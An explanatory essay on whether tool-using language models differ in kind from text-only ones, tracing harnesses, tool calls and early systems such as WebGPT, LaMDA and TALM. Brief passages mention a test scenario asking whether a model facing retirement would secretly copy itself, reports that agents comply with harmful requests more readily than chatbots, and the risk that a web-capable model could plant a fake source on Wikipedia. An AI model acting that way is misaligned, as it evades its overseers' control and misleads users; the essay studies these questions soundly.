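# From text prediction to action: whether language models that use tools differ in kind from models that only generate text

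## What a tool call is and what a difference in kind would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes which piece of text is likely to follow. People first used such models to produce writing, such as essays, summaries and answers to questions. By 2026 the same kind of network, connected to other software, also carries out tasks. NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists writing and debugging code, managing email and shopping among the uses of these systems, which can work autonomously for hours. The mechanism is simple, but someone who understands it fully can still be unsure whether a model that acts is a different kind of thing from a model that writes, or the same thing with more attached to it, partly because "different in kind" can mean at least five things.

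### Next-token prediction, base models and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their imagined network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To turn predictions into writing, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Once "all" stands at the end of the phrase, "the" has a probability of 0.77. A paragraph of two hundred tokens takes two hundred such passes, and the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

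$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

In next-token prediction, a network learns to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. At each position the training program takes the probability *P* that the network gave to the actual next token, computes a loss of −log *P*, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss. If the next token is "all", which the network gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82 in natural logarithms; if it is "that", with a probability of 0.08, the loss is 2.53. The network also learns many facts this way without anyone entering them by hand, because a low loss on text such as "The square root of 4 is 2" requires giving "2" a high probability after "is".

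This first stage, pretraining, produces the base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model continues text, so given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper. Further training, called post-training, makes the model more useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

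Reinforcement learning has no target text. After it, the network still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities no longer estimate how an existing document continues. They are now part of what Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) calls, using the field's term, a policy, which is the probability of each possible action in a given situation. Arguments about language models often shift between two readings of "it only predicts the next token." As a description of the output format, the phrase fits a base model and the most heavily trained agent equally well, but as a description of what training aims at, it stops being accurate once reinforcement learning begins.

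### One multiplication, token by token

Shanahan (2024), in *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”*, calls a network of this sort the "bare-bones" model and points out that it "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". For a model that uses tools, that larger system is the harness, the software that feeds text to the model, executes its tool calls, returns the results and determines when to stop. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but acknowledges that several products call everything except the model a harness. This broad use is simpler and loses little, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also adopts it, applying the word to the whole layer through which a model "produces effects outside the model itself".

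Suppose a user asks for 4,817 × 396. The harness does not pass on the question alone. It assembles a context out of standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's message, and ends it with a marker that opens the model's turn. The tool description is ordinary text too: a name, `calculator`, the argument that it takes, and a sentence on what it is for. The run then goes roughly as follows. (Real models split numbers into smaller pieces and wrap the call in more punctuation.)

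| Step | Component | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | network | a marker that opens a tool call |
| 2 | network | `calculator` |
| 3 | network | `4817` |
| 4 | network | `*` |
| 5 | network | `396` |
| 6 | network | a marker that closes the call |
| 7 | harness | `1907532`, labelled as a tool result |
| 8 to 12 | network | `4,817`, `×`, `396`, `=`, `1,907,532` |
| 13 | network | a marker that ends the turn |

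At step 1 the network could continue with the opening word of a sentence, the first digit of a guess, or the marker. In a model trained to make tool calls, the marker gets most of the probability. At steps 3 to 5 the network copies numbers from the user's question. When the closing marker appears, the multiplication has not yet been done, and the context contains only a string in the form of a request. The harness then recognises the string as a call, looks up the function with that name, runs it as any program would, and writes the product into the context. Then it runs the network again on the longer sequence. The returned digits are more input, of the same form as the user's question, and they make `1,907,532` by far the most likely continuation after the equals sign. Since the next stretch of output contains no call, the harness stops and displays it.

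Without the calculator, the network would have to generate the digits of the answer itself. It might do so directly, or it might first write out some working, such as subtracting 4,817 × 4 (19,268) from 4,817 × 400 (1,926,800). Like a tool call, this working is text generated on the way to the answer, but no harness is involved.

The network receives information about the world, including whether its last action worked, only as text from the harness. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* demonstrates this with a working loop in fewer than 350 lines of code. The network keeps nothing from one request to the next. In the first version of the program, a user mentions that his shirt is blue, asks what colour it is, and gets the reply that the model cannot know. The fix is to resend the entire conversation with each request. Later the program offers tools for reading a room's temperature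 and turning on the heat, neither of which is connected to any hardware. The thermometer function always returns 25, and the heating function returns a sentence saying that the heat is on. The model (a small one, Mistral Small) calls both and tells the user that it has turned on the heat. When the heating function returned an empty string instead, the model called it successfully but then said it had no access to external tools.

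### Tools that compute, perceive or change something

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. It sorts tools by what they do. Computation tools, such as a calculator, work something out. Perception tools, such as a function that returns the current time, get information about the environment. Action tools change the environment's state, for example by posting a message on a website. One tool can do several of these. A search engine both computes similarities and fetches documents, and SQL, the standard language for databases, can calculate a square root, read a customer's name or insert a new record, depending on the command the model writes.

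Researchers classify tools differently. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* puts calculators under "reasoning" and running code under "action", presumably because code can do nearly anything. Wang and colleagues put both the calculator and a Python interpreter under computation. In NIST's scheme, the multiplication above could therefore count as reasoning or action, depending on whether the harness offered a calculator or a code interpreter, even though both would return the same seven digits.

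The sorting matters because Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard introduction to AI, define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Wang and colleagues apply this definition to language models. Perception tools serve as sensors and action tools as actuators, but a calculator is neither, because the product of 4,817 and 396 follows from two numbers already in the context, and computing it doesn't change the world. They conclude that a model with only computation tools is arguably not an agent.

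On this reading, a system counts as an agent if it has tools for perception or action. Wang and colleagues accept either one, which is looser than Russell and Norvig's definition, which requires both. But requiring tools is stricter, because Russell and Norvig count displaying something on a screen as an action and keystrokes as percepts, so a chatbot with no tools also qualifies. They remark that one could view even a hand-held calculator as an agent, but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They intend the notion for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. Their formula for an agent, architecture plus program, closely resembles the one that Hugging Face reports from current practice, model plus harness. In both, the network is only part of the agent.

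Pure computation is now a small part of tool use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools that developers had published under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Reasoning tools, the category that includes calculators, accounted for 3.3 percent of downloads. Tools that modify something outside the model rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Downloads count installations, not calls, so these figures reflect what developers set up more than what models did.

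### Five questions

A tool-using system might differ from a text-only model in what its network does, where its ability comes from, which problems it solves, how it behaves, or what sort of thing it is. It may differ in some of these ways but not others, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

*Operation* concerns whether the network does anything besides predict tokens. The evidence has to come from what the network computes when it produces a call. The output format can't settle the question, since a harness can execute only what arrives as tokens. If researchers found machinery that engages for tool calls and plays no part in ordinary writing, that would be a difference in kind. If instead the network assigns a probability to the marker that opens a call much as it does to the word "however", using general machinery on a different context, then tool calls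 are one more genre of text and the difference is of degree.

*Origin*, or where the ability to use tools comes from, depends on how much of that ability a base model already has. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three methods of getting a model to use tools: prompting it without changing its weights, supervised training on examples of tool use, and reinforcement learning on the results. If a base model sometimes makes sensible calls when its prompt contains only tool descriptions and a few examples, post-training has raised the rate of something the model could already do. If no prompt or number of attempts produces a working sequence of calls, but training on the consequences of actions does, the ability has a source that text prediction lacks.

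Supervised fine-tuning fits neither description neatly. Its objective is still next-token prediction, but on text assembled for the purpose. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for instance, describes adding function-calling data to a fine-tuning stage built on long reasoning traces. Comparisons are cleanest where several post-trained models share one base. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes such a family, OLMo 3 7B, in which two lines go through supervised fine-tuning, one towards explicit reasoning and one towards conversation, and a third applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Even then, the pretraining text can blur the comparison. If it includes thousands of trajectories, the full records of tool-using runs, the base model has already been trained on examples of tool use.

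*Reach* concerns whether the system can solve problems that a text-only model cannot. Wang and colleagues distinguish tools that *facilitate* a task the model could do anyway from tools that *extend* the model to tasks it could not do. Solving the same problems more often or more efficiently is a gain of degree, whereas a difference in kind would be a class of problems that the text-only model fails however many attempts it gets. Multiplication is a doubtful case, because a model can write out the working and will sometimes get it right. Telling the current time seems a clear case, because the time is not in the weights. Yet a random guess has a 1 in 1,440 chance of being right to the minute, so a test that counts a problem as solved after one success in very many attempts could wrongly credit the text-only model. Telling the time is also a minor extension, because a user could help the model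 just as much by typing in the time. A stronger result would involve problems where the model lacks more than a fact.

*Conduct* concerns whether the model behaves differently when its output has effects. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. But the two settings also differ in inputs, outputs, interaction with the environment and internal processing, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads a short paragraph saying that its weights will be retired tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation would receive a long input containing lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office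 gossip, with an email about a model update somewhere in the middle, and would not be asked the question. The difference is one of degree if researchers can trace a change in behaviour to longer, messier inputs that produce the same change in a chatbot. It is one of kind if the tendencies a model shows in conversation are no guide to its actions, or if the prospect of real effects changes its behaviour with everything else held equal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that answers carry over to actions, but they call the matter an open empirical question.

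The remaining question, *Standing*, is whether the system is an agent in a stronger sense than Russell and Norvig's, such as one that requires beliefs or goals of its own. Shanahan arranges systems built on language models in a hierarchy and holds that talk of belief needs fewer caveats for systems higher up, which treats at least that part of Standing as a matter of degree. Anyone who claims a difference in kind has to name a condition that some tool-using system meets and that no text-only chatbot could meet, however good its text. They also have to specify whether the network meets it alone or only together with its harness, because the two together might keep a goal over several days, for example, while the network starts afresh at every call.

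## 2019 to 2022: text-only models and the first ones trained to use tools

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-3, released in 2020, only predicted text. Neither came with a harness that could execute a tool call, and neither was trained to produce one. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reported that GPT-2, trained on millions of web pages, would attempt a task if its prompt implied one. Given a document followed by questions about it, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test. It matched or beat three of the four systems it was compared with, without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples.

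GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (weights), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did not update these weights after pretraining and specified each task "purely via text interaction". The prompt contained an instruction, usually 10 to 100 worked examples, and the case to complete. Prompted this way, GPT-3 wrote 200-word news articles so fluent that American readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written them only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Factual errors could still reveal that a machine had written an article, because the model worked from a headline and could not look up the event.

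### Addition without a calculator

Arithmetic gives a clearer measure of what models lacked without tools, because a pocket calculator is equally accurate on numbers of any length that fits its display. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 2,000 questions of each type, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only 80.2 percent of three-digit additions, about 25 percent of four-digit ones and 9 percent of five-digit ones. It got 29.2 percent of two-digit multiplications right. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that without examples, its accuracy fell from 76.9 percent on two-digit additions to 0.65 percent on five-digit ones.

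GPT-3 did more than recite sums from its training text. Brown and colleagues searched that text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. Many of the model's wrong answers also looked like calculation errors, such as failing to carry a 1. Pretraining had apparently produced some procedure for adding, which became less reliable as the number of steps grew.

A calculator would have fixed this, but fine-tuning was another possible fix. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to split numbers into digits and work through them in order. Calculon did well on the four- and five-digit additions and subtractions that the far larger GPT-3 had failed at, though it did not master multiplication. For addition, then, a calculator falls on the "facilitate" side of Wang and colleagues'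 distinction, because a language model can learn to add in writing and the calculator makes this easy and reliable.

### Commands in games and sums in solutions

Some systems of this period connected language models to outside information without tool calls. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced in 2020, fetched Wikipedia passages without the model generating a request for them. In the systems described next, the model's own output triggered a program.

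The earliest of these models played text games, in which the player reads a description of a scene, types a command and reads what happens. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 on records of people playing such games. The resulting model, CALM, used the history of a game to write a short list of commands worth trying. A separate agent, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the score, ranked these commands and picked one, which the game then executed. On games absent from CALM's training data, the average score was 69 percent higher than the previous best system's. On half of these games, CALM and the agent matched or beat systems that received a list of valid commands from the game.

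CALM proposed commands at every turn, since typing commands is the only way to act in a text game. This was still close to ordinary text prediction, because CALM supplied commands a human player might plausibly type next, and the other component chose among them to raise the score. CALM is therefore a weak example of a language model that acts. It does show how much a text predictor can contribute to acting, because human players' commands are predictable and sensible enough to give the other component useful options.

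A year later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, gave GPT-3 models a calculator. They trained the models on about 7,500 school-level word problems with written solutions from GSM8K, a dataset they had collected. A program and a fine-tuned model inserted an annotation in double angle brackets, such as `<<12*8=96>>`, wherever a solution contained a calculation. No calculator ran during training. The annotations were "all just tokens", and the models learned to write them, including the results, the same way they learned the surrounding sentences.

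The calculator was used only at test time. When the network wrote the opening brackets, an expression and an equals sign, the harness evaluated the expression in Python and inserted the result instead of letting the network generate it. If Python returned an error, the network continued as usual. The calculator therefore ran only when the network wrote an annotation, and the training solutions included some calculations without annotations because the automatic annotation had skipped them.

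The calculator prevented arithmetic errors but not other mistakes. In one problem, Cindy's maths and science books weigh 2 pounds each, her French book weighs 4, her English book weighs 3, and her history book weighs twice as much as her English book. The total is 17 pounds. The largest model did every sum correctly but answered 25, because it doubled the combined weight of the French and English books, 7 pounds, to get the weight of the history book.

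Writing out the steps also mattered. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when it wrote a full solution, and 5.2 percent when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to give the answer directly. A direct answer includes no calculations for a calculator to evaluate, so the drop presumably comes from losing both the written steps and the calculator.

### WebGPT: a browser made of text

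In December 2021, a language model also took over choosing the actions. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only web browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with it. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on a page, scroll, return to the top or to the previous page, quote a passage, and stop. The software running the model ignored any other output but counted it towards a limit on the number of actions.

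One question from the test set asked why people decided that certain words were "bad" and unfit for social settings. Nakano and colleagues publish WebGPT's answer and the sources it collected. Under the rules of their browser, an episode leading to such an answer goes as follows (the wording of the search is an illustration):

1. The harness writes a prompt containing the question and a summary of the state of the browser.
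2. The network writes a command, such as `Search why are some words bad`. The harness sends the query to Bing, discards results from Reddit and Quora so that the model can't copy an answer from there, and turns the rest into a plain page of numbered links.
3. The harness starts a fresh prompt with the new page in it. The network has no memory of the search beyond a line in the summary of past actions. It writes `Clicked on link` and a number, and the harness downloads that page and strips it down to text. If the page shares a run of ten words with the question, the harness shows an error message instead.
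4. The network moves around the page with commands such as `Scrolled down 2` or `Find in page:` and a phrase. Each command leads to another fresh prompt.
5. When a useful passage appears, the network writes `Quote:` and the passage, or just its opening and closing words. The harness checks that the text really is on the page and stores it with the page's title and address. For this question WebGPT gathered five quotations, three of them from a single Vermont Public Radio page.
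6. Browsing stops when the network writes `End: Answer`, or when it reaches the limit on actions (100 in the main tests) or on the total length of quotations.
7. The harness prompts the network one last time, with only the question and the numbered quotations, and the network writes its answer. The published one cites two of the five quotations, both from the radio station.

The commands for links and scrolling are in the past tense, like entries in a log. In form, the network is continuing a record of someone's browsing, one line at a time, and the harness carries out the action each line describes.

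To teach the model this, contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations in a graphical version of the same browser. Nakano and colleagues first trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' commands. People also compared pairs of the model's answers 21,548 times and marked which was better. Nakano and colleagues used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of more than 5,000 hours of human work.

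The best system ran the imitation-trained model 64 times on each question and returned the answer that the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. Picking the best of 64 accounts for much of this, since judges preferred the picked answers to single answers from the same model in 68 percent of comparisons. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. Judges preferred the resulting answers to those from imitation alone 58 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning added little when the system also picked the best of 64.

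Nakano and colleagues read the 56 percent as "human-level usage of the text-based browser", which is generous. The judges rated finished answers, in which good writing can make up for poor searching, and the comparison set the best of 64 WebGPT attempts against a person's single attempt. WebGPT's browsing also had flaws. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will come true, it found an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

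WebGPT could read the web but had almost no way to change it. It could send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but it could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues explain that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model ever happened to try it.

### LaMDA: three tools behind one line of text

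*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) describes Google's chat model of the same name, with a calculator, a translator and a search system. The model first drafts a reply as any chat model would. Then, in a research phase, the same network reads the conversation and the draft and writes a line that begins with either `TS`, for "toolset", or `User`. The harness sends the line to the toolset or the user accordingly. Search results go back into the context, and the network writes another line. This repeats until the network addresses the user or reaches a limit (four queries in one worked example).

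The harness tries each query on all three tools, in a fixed order, and joins together whatever comes back, so the network does not select a tool. The calculator, for example, can't parse "How old is Rafael Nadal?" and returns nothing. The network determines whether to look something up, how to phrase the query, and what to do with the result. Thoppilan and colleagues stress that the queries come entirely from fine-tuning, not from hand-written rules.

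One of the authors asked LaMDA about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft reply ended with the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is close to impossible because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. In the research phase, the network wrote the query "Miró and Gascoigne" and got back a passage from a museum's website about how late in life she began to exhibit. It then repeated the query, and the toolset returned the second-ranked passage, which mentioned her earlier practice of Japanese flower arranging. The final reply dropped the claim about Miró, added the flower arranging and gave a link.

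The network learned to do this from crowdworkers, who read the model's statements, decided which ones needed checking, typed queries into the same text interface that the model would use, and rewrote the statements to fit what they found. This produced 40,000 annotated turns of dialogue, and people labelled the model's own attempts in another 9,000 turns as correct or incorrect. After fine-tuning, known sources supported 73.2 percent of the model's replies that made claims about the outside world. Crowdworkers with access to the same kind of search still did considerably better.

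### MRKL and TALM

Two systems from May 2022 needed far less human labour. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) proposed a trained router that would send each input to the most suitable module, such as a language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a company database. Their company, AI21 Labs, built a version called Jurassic-X. The paper focuses on turning a question in ordinary English into the numbers and operation that a calculator needs.

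For this they used a language model with 7 billion parameters and a method called prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of artificial tokens (here ten) placed before every input. A program generated the training examples by filling in templates. After training on one-digit additions alone, the system answered every test question correctly for numbers of up to nine digits. Karpas and colleagues compared this with GPT-3's 9.3 percent on five-digit addition. But the two figures measure different abilities, because GPT-3 had to add the numbers, while the 7-billion-parameter model only had to copy them, which is not much harder with five digits than with one.

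The remaining errors were in interpreting the language of the questions. A model trained on numerals answered only 15.6 percent of questions correctly when the numbers were written as words, as in "twenty seven plus thirteen". A model trained on number words handled numerals almost perfectly. Karpas and colleagues also tried the language model without this training, giving it a few examples in its prompt. They report that it extracted the right operation "in many cases" but was "far from perfect".

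*TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022), a paper from Google, used much smaller models, of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Its format is close to the one models use today. When the model writes the marker `|result`, the harness runs the tool. For general-knowledge questions the tool was a search system, and for mathematical word problems it was a program that evaluates formulas.

Training began with 150 demonstrations for the knowledge questions and about 2,000 for the mathematics. The models then produced their own examples. For each question with a known answer, the model generated up to 600 attempts, each with its own tool call, and the training program kept those that ended in the right answer. Parisi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the enlarged collection and repeated the process. They describe this as a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of one or zero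 for each attempt. After a single round, the models performed substantially better than those trained on the demonstrations alone.

On the knowledge questions, the smallest model with search outscored the largest without it, despite having less than a tenth of the parameters. The search was unusually easy, though, because its index contained only the passages where the dataset's compilers had found the answers. Parisi and colleagues also tried a public search engine instead and asked what Wordle is. The model with search described the online word game, which had become popular after the training data ended, while the model without search answered "a word generator". In every task the model made one call and then answered, so the experiments did not test whether it could judge when a tool was worth using or plan a series of calls.

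| System | Tools | Examples that taught tool use | From pretraining alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3 (2019, 2020) | none | none | not tested at release |
| CALM (2020) | commands in text games | records of human play | no |
| GSM8K models (2021) | calculator | about 7,500 annotated solutions | no |
| WebGPT (2021) | web search, text browser | 6,209 demonstrations; 21,548 comparisons | no |
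| LaMDA (2022) | calculator, translator, search | 40,000 annotated turns; 9,000 labelled turns | no |
| Jurassic-X (2022) | calculator | questions generated from templates | partly: a prompt worked "in many cases" |
| TALM (2022) | search, formula solver | 150 and about 2,000 demonstrations, then its own successes | no |

### Whether GPT-3 could have used tools

*Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey of this early work, says that models which call outside programs "arguably depart from the classical language modeling paradigm". The systems in the table departed from it mostly in their harnesses. Each network still learned to write its calls, or the arguments for them, by predicting tokens in examples. None of the systems was a general-purpose agent, as Hu and colleagues also note. Each had a few tools, which its developers had chosen for one kind of task.

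The training sets for tool use were also tiny compared with the pretraining data. LaMDA was pretrained on 1.56 trillion words and learned to look things up from 40,000 turns of dialogue. Nakano and colleagues used 6,209 browsing sessions, too few to teach a model to read, and they attribute its reading comprehension and ability to compose an answer to pretraining. The demonstrations taught the format and, to some extent, when to search, what to quote and when to stop.

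The column of noes records how developers produced the ability, not whether a prompt could have produced it, so GPT-3 may not have needed even that much training. According to Nakano and colleagues, a model with only pretraining "would not be able to use our text-based browser", because it does not know the format of valid commands. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of WebGPT that training the model to copy human demonstrations "gives it the ability" to use the browser. But not knowing a format is a minor obstacle, since WebGPT had about ten commands and a description of them would have fitted easily into a prompt.

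In June 2021, half a year before WebGPT, a developer posting as sharifshameem (2021) used prompts to connect GPT-3 to Chrome and gave it the objective "please buy me Airpods". Web pages were too long for GPT-3's context, so the program split each page into pieces, had the model propose an action for each piece, and used another prompt to select the best proposal. GPT-3 reached the product page but then got stuck on Walmart's privacy policy.

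By the late summer of 2022 such attempts were becoming more common. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) includes a version of GPT-3 that had to add long numbers by calling small programs, guided only by examples in its prompt. A month later Nat Friedman published natbot, which drives a browser by passing GPT-3 a representation of the page (Willison 2022, *nat/natbot*). The evidence is thin. One of these cases is a single shopping trip that failed, and by the end of 2021 OpenAI also offered a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, so a success with "GPT-3" may not be due to pretraining alone. Systematic tests of prompted and self-taught tool use came only with ReAct, in late 2022, and Toolformer, in 2023. Still, the shopping trip indicates that GPT-3 had some ability to operate a browser, though it was too unreliable to be useful, and in 2020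 nobody had built the software needed to make use of it.

GPT-2 is different, because a harness and a well-written prompt would probably have done little for it. CALM and Calculon, the two systems that got useful commands or long sums out of GPT-2, both relied on fine-tuning. To use an unfamiliar tool from a prompt, a model has to pick up a pattern from a description or a few examples, and Brown and colleagues found that smaller models were much worse at this. Even with examples in the prompt, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, more than eight times the size of GPT-2, got only about half of its two-digit additions and subtractions right.

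## 2021 to 2024: why predicting an agent's actions is not yet acting

WebGPT, LaMDA and CALM all learned to act by predicting records of people acting, but such records omit some of what those people knew. Suppose one of WebGPT's contractors quoted a website and stopped because they already knew it was reliable. The record would contain the quotation and the stop, but not that knowledge. A network trained on many such records learns that people who quote a page and stop have usually found a good page. When the network itself quotes a page and stops, this pattern leads it to predict a good answer, even without the contractor's knowledge of the site.

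Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) turned this worry into a mathematical argument in *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report. It is the strongest formal case for a difference in kind between predicting and acting, because it applies even to a perfect predictor with unlimited data. They call the error self-delusion, a term that describes the probabilities a model assigns and doesn't imply that the model has experiences.

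### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on an action means treating it as evidence and updating beliefs about what may have caused it. Intervening means setting the action from outside, so that it is no longer evidence about its usual causes but still has effects. For example, a colleague arriving with an umbrella is evidence of a bad forecast, but if you hand her the umbrella at the door, her having it is not evidence about the forecast, though it will still keep her dry.

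Suppose treasure lies behind a left or a right door with equal probability. An expert who knows where it is opens the correct door 90 percent of the time. A model learns from records that list the doors the expert opened and what lay behind them, but not what the expert knew. It predicts "left" half the time, which is accurate. Now the model plays in the expert's place and samples "left". Conditioning on that choice gives

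$$P(\text{treasure left}\mid \text{left})=\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

whereas intervening leaves the belief where it was:

$$P(\text{treasure left}\mid do(\text{left}))=0.5$$

The first figure is correct when the expert chooses but wrong when the model does, because the model's choice was no better than a coin toss. In Ortega and colleagues' version, one box holds a prize and another a frog, and the expert always picks the prize. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picks.

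Training pushes the model towards the first calculation. An expert made every choice in the records, so a model that treats choices as evidence predicts what follows with a lower loss. In use, the model's own output goes back into its context as ordinary tokens, so a "left" that it sampled looks the same as a "left" that an expert chose. According to Ortega and colleagues, the bias remains however expressive the model is and however much data it has.

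In fiction the same inference does no harm, because a novelist who writes that the hero opened the left door can then put the treasure there. Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning and intervening give the same answer when the choice comes first and the location depends on it. The inference can cause errors when the result of an action depends on facts outside the text, as it does when a model runs a command on a real computer.

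### The empty room

The model opens the left door and the room is empty. If the light is good, both calculations now put the treasure on the right, and the model has made only one false prediction.

Suppose instead that the light is dim and a glance is correct only 80 percent of the time. The game lasts many rounds, and the treasure stays where it is. In every round, the expert in the records still chose correctly 90 percent of the time. The table shows what happens when a model opens the left door every time and sees nothing.

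| Empty rooms seen on the left | Belief in left, conditioning | Chance of choosing left next | Belief in left, intervening | Chance of choosing left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Under conditioning, the model becomes more confident the more often it looks into an empty room. Each choice of "left" multiplies the odds in favour of left by 9 (0.9 to 0.1), and each empty glimpse only divides them by 4 (0.8 to 0.2), so every round more than doubles them. Under intervening, only the glimpses count. In general, if θ is the hidden fact, *a* the model's action and *o* what it then observes, the two calculations differ by a single factor:

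$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

Ortega and colleagues ran both calculations on a game with five slot machines. One machine paid out 75 percent of the time and the other four paid out 25 percent. The expert that the agent was meant to imitate picked the best machine 60 percent of the time. They published three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the agent settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. With intervening, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

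In language, the hidden fact might be anything the writers of the training text knew. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu. When told that the menu has tacos instead, it agrees, but it answers "cheeseburgers" again when the customer repeats the question. Real models make similar errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. The later errors were therefore often due to the answer already in the context rather than a lack of knowledge. Both models had been through post-training, so the methods used at the time had not removed the problem.

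### Agents inside a predictor

The opposing view also starts from the fact that a good predictor infers things about whoever wrote the text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models come to contain usable models of agents through this inference. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a model has to estimate the writer's beliefs and goals to predict the next word well. Those estimates then steer the text it generates.

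Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without saying who wrote what. Although the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, most of the network's own articles were coherent, with 31 percent fitting the first type of author and 33 percent the second. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, 89 percent of the statements generated were ones that such an author believes.

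The simulator thesis, which also dates from 2022, separates the network from the characters in its text. On this view, the network resembles a set of physical laws, and agents are among the things that can arise under them. One opening produces a character who plans a robbery, another a detective who prevents it, and a third a weather report, which involves no agent. The network has no preference among them, because pretraining never carries out its output and scores the results.

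If these views are right, a model that predicts text already has some of the abilities it needs to act. For example, a record of someone operating a browser is text written by an agent with a goal, so a model that can continue the record has much of what it needs to operate a browser. Andreas is more cautious. He says his examples show narrow slices of belief and desire, and that language models lacked components that robust agents need, including long-term memory and a way to solve planning problems. He regards text prediction as a starting point for building agents.

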